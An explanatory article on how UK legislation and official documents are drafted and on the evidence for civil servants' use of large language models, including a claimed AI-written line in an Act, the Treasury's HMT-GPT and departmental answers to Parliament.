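# The UK government's use of AI to draft laws and official documents

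## How British laws and government documents are written

Civil servants in the United Kingdom write most of the country's new laws, along with a far larger volume of briefings, letters, consultation papers and guidance. They now do some of this writing with large language models (LLMs). An LLM is software trained on large amounts of text to produce new text on request; ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot all run on LLMs. In April 2026 the New Statesman, a political magazine, cited unnamed officials in reporting that text from an LLM had entered an Act of Parliament. How much that matters depends a good deal on which text it was. Different people write the many documents that accompany an Act, and most of those documents are not law.

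Acts of Parliament are primary legislation, and each begins as a bill. Ministers also make secondary legislation, through regulations and orders, under powers that an Act gives them. Most secondary legislation takes the form of statutory instruments.

### From policy to bill

Most government bills start in a department, where officials work out what the minister wants to change. They often consult the public first. The government starts more than 700 consultations a year, according to a 2024 ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*. Officials read the replies, write advice for ministers and bid for one of the limited slots in the coming session of Parliament.

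Once ministers have settled the policy, the department's legal advisers, most of whom belong to the Government Legal Department, write instructions for the people who will draft the bill. These instructions normally describe, in ordinary prose, the present law and the change the minister wants. They do not normally include draft clauses, so the drafter works from the aim rather than from somebody else's wording.

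The drafters are specialist government lawyers in the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and the cabinet. William Gladstone created the OPC in 1869 because the quality of bills varied between departments, according to a profile of its current head in the magazine Civil Service World (Brecknell, 2026). It started with two drafters and five support staff, and about 50 people work there now. Counsel tend to stay for their whole careers, so the office will lose a lot of experience when about ten of them retire in the next seven to nine years.

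Jessica de Mounteney, who runs the office as First Parliamentary Counsel, told Brecknell that the work varies a lot. In easy cases, counsel receives full instructions, writes a draft, and finishes the job with a second draft after a few comments from the department. Land law reform can go like that because the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, may have spent years on the proposals. In hard cases, counsel gets little more than an idea and develops it with officials and departmental lawyers. The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which Parliament passed in a single day in April 2025, began with ministers sure that they needed something quickly but unsure what. The Coronavirus Act 2020 took weeks, and at one point almost half the office was working on it.

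In every case, counsel helps the department work out the policy as well as putting it into legal language. De Mounteney said that her office sometimes has to explain to a department that its request would not change the law, because the request doesn't go far enough or is based on a misunderstanding of existing law. In her view, when a clause is very hard to write, the policy behind it usually doesn't make sense. Suppose a minister wants large employers to publish their accident figures. Counsel has to ask how many staff make an employer large and whether agency workers count. These are policy questions that a minister has to answer, and quite possibly nobody has thought about them before counsel asks.

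While counsel drafts, the department writes the papers that go with the bill. Explanatory notes describe in plain language what each clause does. They are not part of the law, but judges consult them for context when the meaning of an Act is disputed. An impact assessment sets out the expected costs and benefits of the policy and compares it with other options, including doing nothing. Departments also write memoranda on human rights and on any powers the bill would give ministers.

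### Through Parliament

A bill can start in either the House of Commons or the House of Lords, and it goes through much the same stages in both:

1. At first reading the House receives the bill, without debate.
2. At second reading members debate its general principles.
3. In committee, members go through it clause by clause and can amend it.
4. At report stage the whole House can make further amendments.
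5. Third reading is the last debate in that House, and usually a short one.

The second House then repeats the process. If it changes the text, the bill goes back and forth until the two Houses agree on the wording. The King then gives royal assent and the bill becomes an Act.

A bill's text can change a great deal as it goes through Parliament. De Mounteney's predecessor, Elizabeth Gardiner, compared the experience to crafting an elephant and then learning that legislators had wanted a crocodile. Counsel drafts the government's amendments, which are the most likely to succeed. Other MPs can get help with theirs from the Public Bill Office, a team of Commons officials. In *Legislative Drafting*, a written answer on behalf of the House of Commons Commission, Smith (2026) said that the office's staff have access to Copilot Chat, as all parliamentary account holders do, and that nobody records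 whether or when they use it. The MP who tables an amendment takes responsibility for it.

A finished Act may contain words from several drafters, some of them outside government. The printed Act doesn't show who wrote which words, so tracing a phrase to its author, human or AI, would require the drafting files.

### Secondary legislation

Acts often set a framework and leave ministers to fill in the detail later by statutory instrument. This detail might be the level of a fee, a technical standard or the date on which a duty begins. Statutory instruments can also deal with major matters, and the English lockdown rules of 2020 were made this way. In a typical year, Parliament passes a few dozen Acts and ministers make well over a thousand instruments.

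Departments generally draft these themselves, as Smith's answer also confirmed. The OPC's small corps of career drafters therefore never sees most of them.

Parliament sees these instruments only briefly. Under the "negative" procedure, an instrument stands as law unless either House votes it down, normally within 40 days. Under the "affirmative" procedure, both Houses have to approve it. Members normally cannot amend the text under either procedure, so they can only accept or reject it as a whole. They nearly always accept it, and for more than four decades after 1979 the Commons did not reject a single instrument. A committee of both Houses checks whether the drafting is legally sound, and a Lords committee draws attention to instruments that raise policy concerns, but instruments do not get the clause-by-clause debate that a bill gets.

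Text from an LLM is probably more likely to slip into law unnoticed this way, because the volume is greater, the drafters are less specialised and fewer people read the result. This is an inference from how the system works, not evidence that it has happened.

### Where a language model could come in

An LLM could help at almost all of these points by writing new text, checking text that a person wrote, summarising a long document or searching for a relevant one.

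| Text | Who normally writes it | What an LLM could do | Is it law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to ministers | Policy officials | Sort consultation replies, summarise evidence, write a first draft | No |
| Instructions to counsel | Government lawyers | Find the existing law, summarise the policy papers | No |
| Clauses of a bill | The OPC | Search older Acts, check cross-references, propose wording | Yes, once the bill becomes an Act |
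| Explanatory notes | The department | Turn clauses into plain language | No, though courts may consult them |
| Impact assessment | The department | Summarise research, draft the text around the figures | No |
| Amendments | The OPC for the government; other members with help from parliamentary staff | Propose wording, check it against the bill | Yes, if Parliament accepts them |
| Statutory instruments | Departments | All of the above | Yes |

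These uses of AI differ, though people, including headline writers, might describe any of them as AI drafting a law. An official who asks Copilot to shorten a briefing is doing something very different from a lawyer who pastes a model's clause into a bill, and a search tool that finds a forgotten section of an old Act doesn't produce any new text.

Documents that are not law still influence decisions. An MP who is short of time may read a bill's explanatory notes instead of its clauses. If an AI model has changed "may" to "must" in the notes, that MP will debate a duty that the bill does not contain. A summary of consultation replies can also leave out an objection that would have changed the minister's mind.

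Using an LLM to draft clauses carries a further risk. A human drafter who finds a gap in the policy, as in the agency workers example, can stop and ask. An LLM given the same request will often return a complete clause that fills the gap, and unless a reader notices, the bill will contain a policy choice that no minister made. A careful user can ask the model to list the open questions first, but whether models can do that well enough is disputed. In January 2026, de Mounteney doubted that they could yet interrogate a policy proposal.

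### How an LLM produces text, and why it can be wrong

A model splits text into small pieces, roughly words or parts of words. It computes a probability for each piece that might come next, based on the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions closely match real text, then train it further towards answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. The output is fluent because the model is trained to produce text that fits, but a false section number can fit a legal sentence as well as the true one, and the basic procedure does not include looking the number up. A false statement or invented source in a model's output, presented as fact, is usually called a hallucination.

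Statute law also keeps changing, which creates another difficulty for AI models. De Mounteney spent three years consolidating almost three decades of health service legislation into Acts passed in 2006, and within a year or two policy had moved on and there was talk of inserting a section 52A between sections 52 and 53. A model that had learned the original text could reproduce it word for word and still be wrong about the law. One remedy is retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. This helps a good deal, but the software can fetch an out-of-date version, or the model can misread the right one. The better models of late 2026 can search for sources and check their own citations, and they make fewer such mistakes than the models of 2023, but a wrong sentence still reads as smoothly as a right one, so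 somebody who knows the law has to check the text.

### Who runs AI in government

Responsibility for the government's own AI tools has moved several times in three years. The deputy prime minister set up the Incubator for AI (i.AI), the team that builds many of them, in the Cabinet Office in November 2023. Gould confirmed to Parliament in *Prime Minister* (2024) that the new government had decided after the 2024 election to move i.AI to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In January 2025 i.AI merged with three other bodies to form a new Government Digital Service (GDS) inside DSIT. Government Digital Service's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars Programme* (2025) reports that i.AI had produced 22 prototypes. GDS also set up a Public Sector AI Adoption Unit, so the people who built the tools and the people who promoted their use worked in one organisation for about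 eighteen months.

Andy Burnham ended that arrangement soon after becoming prime minister in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet from 22 July, announced the break-up of DSIT. GDS went to an expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, AI adoption across the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which studies risks from advanced models. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office, and gave it a new AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance chairs the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

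In September three ministers wrote to a Commons committee to explain who was now responsible for what. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that a "small number of policy areas" had not yet been assigned to a department. The business department had taken over AI growth, investment and infrastructure. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, serves in both that department and the prime minister's office. According to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), ministers expected to settle the rest by the end of September.

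It is not entirely clear which department i.AI now belongs to. The Government Digital Service (GDS) now lists DCMS as its parent department on its official page, and Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, writes in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that GDS still includes i.AI. But the government's own page, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, still names DSIT, which no longer exists. Most likely, i.AI sits within GDS and therefore within DCMS, while the Cabinet Office leads on getting civil servants to use AI.

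Dunlop thinks the break-up was a mistake, partly because neither of the AI minister's two departments hosts GDS. The government argues that AI adoption is urgent and needs backing from the centre of government. Dunlop replies that GDS struggled to push through digital change during its years in the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office now has both the OPC and the lead on AI adoption, but most likely not the team that built Lex, the government's AI tool for searching and explaining legislation.

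## What the New Statesman reported

The claim that an Act contains an LLM's text comes from Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, a long article that the New Statesman published on 9 April. Will Dunn, the magazine's business editor, wrote in a newsletter about the piece that he had spent a year interviewing dozens of current and former ministers, officials, advisers, technologists and MPs. Most asked him not to name them. He argues more broadly that ministers are handing political power to the makers of AI, and the Act is his opening example.

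Several of his factual claims are easy to confirm, and one or two are wrong in the details. The claim about the Act is the most striking and has the least evidence.

### The Act

Dunn reports that on 20 April 2025 a British official emailed colleagues a Financial Times story about a plan in the United Arab Emirates to use AI to write laws, which the headline called a world first. The officials, who all worked on bringing AI into government, found this funny. "We were tempted to say: 'We got there first,'" one of them told him. They did not say so because they did not see Britain as competing for a title like "the first AI-written line of legislation". Dunn writes that they had chosen not to make public that text written by an LLM had ended up in an Act of Parliament.

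Dunn gives no other evidence. He does not identify the Act, the clause or the model, or say how much text was involved, who put it there, or whether a lawyer rewrote it afterwards. He quotes one unnamed official, but the unqualified statement that the text is in an Act is in his own words. It isn't clear whether the official saw the text go in or heard about it from somebody else. People who roll out AI tools don't normally draft bills, so hearsay is quite possible, although a drafter might tell them about it directly. Simon Case, cabinet secretary until late 2024, defended the idea of AI-written law when asked about it, but none of his quoted remarks confirm that it had happened.

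The joke only makes sense if the text was already in an Act by April 2025, or in a bill close to becoming one. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the Act probably dates from the two and a half years in between. That leaves about a hundred candidates, all from a time when models were much weaker than they are now. Only the drafting files could show which one it is.

"We got there first" is also doubtful if it means first in the world. *AI-Generated Law* (2025), a Schneier on Security blog post from the month after the officials' joke, notes that the Emirati plan was not really a first because at least one law known to be AI-written was already in force.

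The only recorded motive for the secrecy is that the officials didn't care about the title. Dunn does not report that a minister knew, that anyone ordered the officials to keep quiet, or that anyone lied when asked. A few officials choosing not to publicise what they had done is much less sinister than a cover-up, though it left the public just as uninformed.

### What "written by AI" could mean

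Dunn then makes a much broader claim: "British laws are already being written by AI." This describes a continuing practice, whereas the earlier claim was only about some text in one Act.

For the imaginary bill that makes large employers publish their accident figures, a drafter might write the whole clause and accept a model's shorter version of one clumsy sentence. Or the drafter might ask a model for three ways to define "agency worker", pick the second and change half the words. Or somebody might type a one-line description of the policy, get back a finished clause that sets the threshold at 250 staff, and paste it in. In all three cases an LLM's text ends up in an Act, but only in the last does that text settle something a minister should have decided, and even then a careful reader could have caught it.

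Something like the last case seems to happen in the United States. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reported that congressional staffers were using Claude and ChatgPT to write bills, and that the lawyers in Congress who have to fix those bills say it takes them longer than drafting would. In these cases the model produces the draft and a human lawyer edits it, which most people would call writing a law with AI.

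The evidence for the British case supports only the weakest reading, that an Act contains some words produced by a model. The official's phrase "line of legislation" suggests a short passage, but it may be just a figure of speech. The article does not show that a model drafted a clause from a description of the policy alone, or that the OPC routinely works this way.

The weakest reading of the claim hardly needs an informant to support it, though. Some Acts run to hundreds of pages, and by 2025 many of the officials and lawyers who contribute wording had access to a chatbot. It would be a little surprising if no phrase in any recent Act had passed through one. The claim is probably true in this weak sense, which doesn't matter very much, and we can't tell from the article whether it is also true in a more important sense.

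The claim, originally about a line in one unidentified Act, has tended to grow broader when repeated. The magazine's own podcast page, New Statesman's *AI is embedded in the British state*, lists "drafting legislation" among AI's current uses in the state. In May, Dunn gave an interview to a technology podcast, Tech Won't Save Us' *The UK Government's AI Obsession is a Big Risk w/ Will Dunn* (2026). He described the Act as the biggest thing he had found and said that civil servants had told him about it "almost quite glibly". That suggests more than one source, but he again did not name the Act, the clause or the model. The episode's blurb presents the claim as a government policy of "using chatbots to write laws without public consultation".

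### The official reply

On 14 April, five days after the article came out, the Treasury received a parliamentary question about whether it had used AI to help draft legislation or policy in the past 12 months. Lucy Rigby replied on 22 April that the department does not use AI to draft legislation, but that officials do use it for policy drafts, alongside other evidence and their own judgement (HM Treasury, 2026).

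This is a clear denial, but it doesn't address the claim about the Act. It covers only one department and only the period from April 2025 onwards, and the officials were already joking about the text that month. A department could truthfully give the same answer even if an LLM had written part of one of its Acts in 2024. To settle the matter, an answer would have to cover the whole period since late 2022, include the OPC, and define "draft".

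The New Statesman had not attached a correction to the online article by 24 August 2026.

### The cabinet meeting

According to the article, the Labour government's enthusiasm for AI began at a cabinet meeting in November 2024. Patrick Vallance, then science minister, brought in Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and had just won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hassabis told ministers that LLMs could bring economic growth and take over much of the civil service's administrative work. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, urged them to be optimistic.

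Case, who attended as cabinet secretary, told Dunn that ministers had just found out how difficult their jobs were and that the presentations produced "real enthusiasm". He said the ministers thought, "This is the way out of this problem." People were already promising very large savings, though the figure of £45 billion a year came later.

Case's memory of the mood is good evidence. He recalled that ministers had been in office for "a couple of months", but November was four months after the election, so he may have been speaking loosely. Later events also fit his account. According to Civil Service World's *A 'restless and relentless' government*, Starmer announced in January 2025 that Hassabis and the entrepreneur Matt Clifford would help put the government's AI plan into action.

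Dunn's claim that the cabinet agreed its commitment to AI at this meeting, "long before it was announced to the public", looks overstated in light of the same report. The government had appointed Clifford to write the AI plan after the July election, and it published the plan in January, about two months after the meeting. Ministers may well have become keener on AI in November, but they had already publicly begun to pursue it.

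### AI in the 2025 Spending Review

A Spending Review sets government departments' budgets for several years. Departments bid for money, the Treasury looks for weaknesses in the bids, and ministers then argue about the result. Dunn reported that the Treasury used AI to analyse the bids in the review that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, presented in June 2025. He wrote that software made abroad now "helps decide" how much the government spends on housing, schools, hospitals and border control.

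The first part is well supported and was never secret. In January 2025 James Murray, answering for HM Treasury (2025), told Parliament that the department had built its own AI system, HMT-GPT, to support policy makers, and that it was adopting the same "modern, digital approach" for the Spending Review. The trade press also covered it. PublicTechnology's *Departments told to prep for new digital finance data system* (2025) links to an earlier story on the site with a headline about the Treasury deploying AI in the review.

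Darren Jones, then the chief secretary to the Treasury and the minister in charge of the review, talked about it on television. Sky News had given ChatGPT many public documents and asked it to predict the review's winners and losers. It got several right, including health and defence as the biggest winners, and Jones gave it 70%. According to Newsio's *Did ChatGPT get the spending review right?* (2025), a repost of the Sky report, when Jones was asked whether 70% was good enough for government, he replied that the Treasury had its own AI, HMT-GPT, which "helps us pull together all the information across government".

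*Reimagining the Spending Review* (2025), which the Tony Blair Institute published nine months before the New Statesman article, gives the most specific account. It reports that the Treasury had begun using HMT-GPT "to analyse departmental submissions and generate cross-cutting insights". Each Treasury spending team deals with a single department, so two teams can easily fund much the same scheme without noticing. A model given all the bids can identify two that cover the same town or problem. It can also help connect spending plans to their intended results.

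It is harder to say how far this "helps decide" budgets. The Tony Blair Institute describes the process as still "largely manual", with officials reading hundreds of documents in a hurry and ministers bargaining at the end. The institute was arguing for a complete overhaul built around AI, which gave it a reason to make the existing process sound old-fashioned. But the Treasury's own descriptions are consistent with that account. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) says that departments themselves went through their accounts line by line. *Institutionalization of the Spending Review Process* (Miller, 2025), a set of slides on how the UK runs these reviews, lists joint negotiations between departments and help from Number 10's data scientists among the changes made in 2025, but not AI analysis of bids.

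Jones gave similar, ordinary political reasons in his evidence to MPs two weeks after the review. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the chair asked him why the Home Office had got less money. He said the Treasury had started from the prime minister's published priorities, then held discussions with the boards in charge of them, and then with departments. The Home Office's budget fell partly because it expected to spend less on hotels for asylum seekers.

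The tool may still have had some influence. An official who gets a list of overlapping bids will look harder at the bids on the list, and probably less hard at the rest. If the model missed an overlap, or flagged one that wasn't there, it could have affected a negotiation. Working out whether any department got more or less money because of the tool would require its outputs and the officials' notes. The evidence supports the claim that AI helped officials read the bids, but concluding that it helped decide the budgets takes a fairly large further inference.

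Dunn also left out a Treasury tool that sounds closer to actual decision-making. Grice (2025), in *Treasury has turned to AI in its bid to balance the books*, described an AI tool that let cabinet ministers raise or cut departmental budgets on a screen. If their spending broke the chancellor's fiscal rules, the screen flashed red and showed how much income tax would have to rise. According to Grice, the aim was to make ministers face the trade-offs together rather than plead separately for their own departments.

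The point about foreign software is mostly right. In June 2026 Rachel Blake, answering for HM Treasury (2026), told Parliament that HMT-GPT runs on Claude and ChatGPT, both American. Her answer came a year after the review, and the Treasury may have used different models in early 2025, but Britain had no comparable model of its own. The tools around those models can be fairly simple. In September 2025 Emma Reynolds, answering for HM Treasury (2025), listed one retrieval tool and two secure LLMs, which staff use like a chatbot for tasks such as summarising and rewording text.

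Dunn wrongly writes that the review told departments to cut spending by at least 16% in real terms by 2029-30. In HM Treasury's document, that figure applies only to administration budgets, which cover back-office costs. Total departmental budgets were due to grow. The mistake matters to his argument because a government cutting all its spending by a sixth would need AI savings far more than one cutting only back-office costs.

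### Contracts and peers

In his own research, Dunn found more than £476 million in government contracts for AI-related consultancy, mostly awarded since 2022, and 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company. He uses both figures to show how many people stand to gain when the government buys AI.

The government publishes its larger contracts and the Lords publishes a register of members' interests, so a reader could try to repeat both counts. But the article doesn't include a list or a method, and the totals depend heavily on what he counted. A large IT contract that mentions AI in one paragraph could add its full value to the £476 million or nothing at all. The government may also end up paying more or less than a contract's value at award. And a contract for advice about AI may not involve using it, let alone using it for drafting.

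"An interest in an AI company" is just as broad. It could mean a paid seat on the board of a start-up that sells to the government, or shares in Microsoft. Sixty is well under a tenth of the House, and without the names it is hard to know whether to be alarmed. Both figures are plausible, but neither directly shows whether AI wrote part of an Act.

### Chatbot speeches in the Commons

The claim that MPs read out speeches written by chatbots is much better supported, partly because some MPs admit it. Dr Luke Evans, a Conservative MP, says on his website that he was the first to give a Commons speech written by ChatGPT. He did so openly, within weeks of its release in late 2022. The argument since then has been about MPs who don't disclose that they use it.

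Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative former security minister, told Dunn that he sat through three hours of speeches full of the same stock phrases before he lost patience and accused his fellow MPs of reading out "ChatGPT-generated press releases". He took the phrase "I rise to speak", which is common in the US Congress, as a sign that they had used ChatGPT. Other outlets covered the outburst at the time. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* adds that he was referring to Labour MPs, which the New Statesman article leaves out. He may have been right, but he was also criticising his political opponents.

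Reader, a Labour MP, told PoliticsHome that many MPs use tools like ChatGPT every day to draft letters and speeches, and that he thinks AI is necessary when more than 500 emails arrive each week. He and his staff play "ChatGPT Bingo", listening for phrases that suggest a colleague used AI.

The phrase "I rise to speak" has become more common in Parliament. PoliticsHome searched Hansard, the official record of debates, and found it 601 times in the two Houses in roughly the first eight months of 2025. That is a bit more than two and a half times as many as the 227 uses in the same months of 2023. There were 131 in the same part of 2024, but that year is a poor comparison because a general election shut Parliament for several weeks.

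That is still a big change, and there are other signs of it. TechRound's *ChatGPT takes over the Commons* describes a Pimlico Journal analysis of Commons speeches from 2007 to 2025, which found that words such as "underscores" and "streamline" had become far more common since ChatGPT's release.

Counts like these can show that the language of the House has shifted, but they can't prove that a particular MP used a chatbot. Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches* notes that "I rise to speak" was first used in the Commons almost 200 years ago. The 2024 election also brought in more than 300 new MPs, and some of them will have copied each other's openings. Even so, Reader's testimony and the wider change in vocabulary make it very likely that a fair number of MPs were reading out text from a chatbot by 2025, though how many is unknown.

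## What departments told Parliament about AI and legislation

On 10 April 2026, the day after the New Statesman article came out, an MP asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) whether it had used AI to help draft legislation or policy in the past 12 months. Over the next ten days, MPs sent almost the same written question to most other departments. John Hayes, a Conservative who has tabled more than 1,700 written questions in this parliament, sent at least ten of these. The timing strongly suggests a connection to the article, although the questions don't mention it.

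A department writes the answer to a written question, and Parliament publishes it under a minister's name. Under the ministerial code, a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should offer to resign, so an outright lie is unlikely. But the rule also gives officials a reason to choose words that are true on a narrow reading, so small qualifications in these answers deserve attention.

Nineteen departments replied to Hayes's written questions. Ten of the answers are on the website Beyond the Vote, under *Written questions by Hayes*, and the rest are on Parallel Parliament. Both sites republish the parliamentary record.

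| Position on AI in drafting legislation | Departments | Telling words |
|---|---|---|
| The department does not use it | Treasury, Foreign Office, Environment (Defra) | "at present" (Defra only) |
| Staff may get help from AI, but it does not generate legislative content | Transport | "does not centrally use AI" |
| Officials may use it, or already do | Defence, Housing | "may use approved AI tools" (Defence) |
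| Officials across government use it, mostly to check drafts (shared text) | Cabinet Office, Culture, Education, Northern Ireland Office, Scotland Office, Wales Office | "check, critique, and otherwise interrogate drafts" |
| No direct reply about legislation | Home Office, Justice, Work and Pensions, Business and Trade, Energy | "day-to-day" work and similar phrases |
| Reply covers ministers only | Science (DSIT) | "Ministers have not used AI" |
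| No reply before the session ended | Health | "not proved possible to respond" |

### The shared text

The Cabinet Office's answer matters most because it includes the OPC, which drafts government bills. The other 18 departments MPs asked mostly don't draft their own bills. The Treasury could truthfully say that it does not use AI to draft legislation even if the OPC had used AI on every clause of a Treasury bill.

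In a reply of 29 April, republished by Parallel Parliament, the Cabinet Office said it had run out of time to answer before Prorogation, the formal end of the parliamentary session. An MP asked again on 13 May, and Nick Thomas-Symonds, the minister for the Cabinet Office, answered six days later. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026), he wrote that many officials across government draft primary and secondary legislation and that their tools include AI, "most commonly used to check, critique, and otherwise interrogate drafts". He added that AI can help with drafting but that "a lead human drafter" remains responsible for producing the draft.

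By then five other departments had given much the same answer. The earliest dated copy is in Parallel Parliament's *Wales Office* (2026), from 27 April, and the *Scotland Office* and *Northern Ireland Office* pages have versions from the next day. The departments that replied between 20 and 24 April had all used their own words. Somebody at the centre of government most likely wrote a standard reply in late April and sent it round.

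The government has acknowledged to Parliament that officials use AI when drafting both Acts and statutory instruments, which is more than Dunn's unnamed official could establish. Like Dunn's claim that AI was already writing British laws, the government's statement describes a continuing practice, but that practice is checking drafts, which is much less than writing them.

The shared text omits how often officials use AI, which tools they use and which bills they have used them on. "Most commonly" allows for less common uses, which could include producing whole clauses. MPs had asked about each department, but most of those that used the text described the government in general. The Scotland Office answered more carefully, changing "are used" to "can be used" and adding that it had not led any primary legislation in the past 12 months.

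The phrase about a lead human drafter establishes who is responsible for a draft, but not whether that person or a model chose the words. It applies both to a drafter who lets a model tidy one sentence and to one who pastes in a model's finished clause.

Even if an official says that AI only checks drafts, some of its wording could still end up in law, because a drafter may accept a word that the model suggests. That isn't a reason to avoid using AI for checking. Finding undefined terms and broken cross-references is probably among the most useful things an AI model can do for a drafter, and a lawyer who considers each suggestion still makes the decision.

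Thomas-Symonds ended his account of drafting by saying that it is for Parliament to scrutinise and amend legislation as it sees fit. That holds for bills, but his answer also covered secondary legislation, which members normally cannot amend. The Department for Education gave a more relevant safeguard in its answer, saying that qualified lawyers are responsible for drafting and finalising all secondary legislation.

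### Denials and silences

The Foreign Office gave the broadest denial. Seema Malhotra, a junior minister there, wrote on 22 April that staff routinely use AI for administrative tasks, research and putting information into standard templates. She said they do not use it to draft policy advice or prepare draft legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026). The Treasury's denial covered only legislation.

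It isn't clear how either department could be sure. In June Malhotra told an MP that the Foreign Office had approved Copilot for all its staff. Unless somebody examines the logs, the department can't rule out that an official asked Copilot to reword a line of a draft order. Her denial is probably best read as a statement of what the department allows and expects, which is weaker than a finding about what thousands of people did.

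Defra's answer has a more obvious gap, because the question covered the past 12 months and Angela Eagle replied that the department was not using AI tools to draft legislation or policy "at present". In Parallel Parliament's *Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2026), she also described experiments with AI for statutory guidance, for comparing the UK with partner jurisdictions, and for briefing and correspondence. She wrote that these tools were strictly for checking and critiquing drafts. On the same day, Thomas-Symonds described checking and critiquing as a way AI assists with drafting. Defra and the Cabinet Office may well have been describing much the same practice, even though Defra answered no and the Cabinet Office answered yes.

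The Department for Transport, which had tried Copilot with about 1,300 staff, said that it did not "centrally" use AI in legislative or policy decisions. It said that where staff had used such tools, it was for help with tasks such as summarising information or "improving readability", not to generate policy or legislative content. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a model improves readability by rewording sentences, and rewording a clause could change its legal meaning. The department did not say that staff had used AI to reword any clauses.

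Two departments were more open. The Ministry of Defence told Hayes that officials may use approved tools, including LLMs, to help draft legislation, and that they are responsible for approving the results. The housing ministry said its legislation teams were among the staff who use Copilot. Neither department said what the tools contributed.

The other departments spoke about AI in general terms. According to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Justice* (2026), staff at the ministry use it for brainstorming, "clarifying drafting" and finding public information, but the minister didn't specify what they were drafting. The business department mentioned "initial drafts" without identifying the documents. The energy department said that AI supports "drafting and analysis" and, separately, that an expert finalises all legislation. It didn't say that AI helps draft the legislation. The Department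 for Work and Pensions said that staff had access to AI tools and that officials remained responsible for legislative proposals.

DSIT's reply is the oddest because it doesn't say whether officials had used AI to draft legislation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote that officials use Copilot and similar tools "across the breadth of their work". According to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), he also said that ministers had not used AI to draft legislation or policy. Ministers don't normally draft legislation, so hardly anyone would have suspected them of using AI to do it. The omission of officials is harder to excuse because DSIT was also home to i.AI at the time, which had built the government's own legal research tool.

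Two of Northern Ireland's devolved departments, which are separate from the UK government's Northern Ireland Office, gave plainer answers in May, when Patsy McGlone, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, asked them the same question. The justice minister answered "No, legislation is still drafted directly by staff", then said that staff sometimes used AI to generate ideas in the early stages of policy (McGlone, 2026, *AQW 44970/22-27*). The finance department said it had not used AI to help draft legislation or policy (McGlone, 2026, *AQW 45091/22-27*). These are small departments with less to report, and their denials raise the same doubt about how anyone checked. Still, they dealt with legislation and policy separately and covered the whole period.

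### The unidentified Act

None of the 19 departments identified the Act that Dunn's source described, and none confirmed or denied the story. As with the Treasury's answer, the 12 months the MPs asked about probably began too late to include the Act, so every department could have answered in full without mentioning it.

The replies make the story somewhat easier to believe. If officials across government were using AI on draft legislation in 2026, one of them could plausibly have done so two years earlier, when chatbots were already common in offices. But this supports only the weaker claim that a model supplied a few words. An MP asking the Cabinet Office a better question would also need to ask what records counsel had checked before answering.

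### Rules on responsibility and openness

Ministers explained who is responsible for AI-assisted work much more clearly than how their departments use AI. The housing ministry holds authors fully accountable for their documents, whether or not they used AI to help write them. The business department requires people to review AI output. The Northern Ireland Office requires a person to check every use of AI, including in policy work, and bars AI from making final decisions that affect people.

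Much of this follows the AI Playbook, guidance for civil servants that the UK government (2025) published that February. The Playbook expanded on the government's *Generative AI Framework for HMG* from January 2024, which the government then withdrew. The AI Knowledge Hub, a website with guidance, examples and ready-made prompts, followed in May 2025. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in March 2026 that the Hub "supersedes" the Playbook, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She added that more than 221,000 civil servants had taken part in a five-month training programme on using AI, including for drafting advice and correspondence.

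Some departments seem not to have noticed the change. The culture department and the Northern Ireland Office both cited the Playbook in April 2026, and in June the Foreign Office told an MP that the Playbook and the withdrawn Framework governed the use of generative AI. The Hub's own staff were less definite than Baroness Lloyd. An archived copy of AI Knowledge Hub's *How-tos and resources* says the material there is meant to "complement and update" the Playbook, and labels the pages on governance, legal concerns and security as drafts taken from it. Another page warns that the site is not a comprehensive source of AI policy. Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption*, part of a government roadmap, scheduled an update to the Playbook's section on buying AI for April 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the Playbook no longer applying.

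The muddle probably does little harm day to day, because the Playbook's ten principles are also on the AI Knowledge Hub. Officials must verify what a model produces, keep "meaningful human control" and have a person validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. They should also be open with the public about how and where the government uses AI, for example by updating a public register of tools, emailing the Hub about a new tool and sharing prompts with it. The principles include no instruction to mark documents or clauses that AI helped to write.

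The register, called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, contains a record for each tool. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT Parlex* covers Parlex, which i.AI built to search debates, legislation, case law and parliamentary questions. It identifies the team that owns the tool and the senior responsible officer, and states why the team built it and whether an outside supplier was involved. This information is useful to anyone worried that the government has adopted a tool in secret.

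The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a record for Redbox, a chat tool that gave civil servants access to several LLMs. The department states that Redbox is not built into any decision-making process, and that users are responsible for their prompts and for what they do with the answers. It advises them to check the answers, especially before making any legal use of them. The public can learn from the record that Redbox exists and who is responsible if an official misuses it, but not whether it produced a paragraph of a particular briefing.

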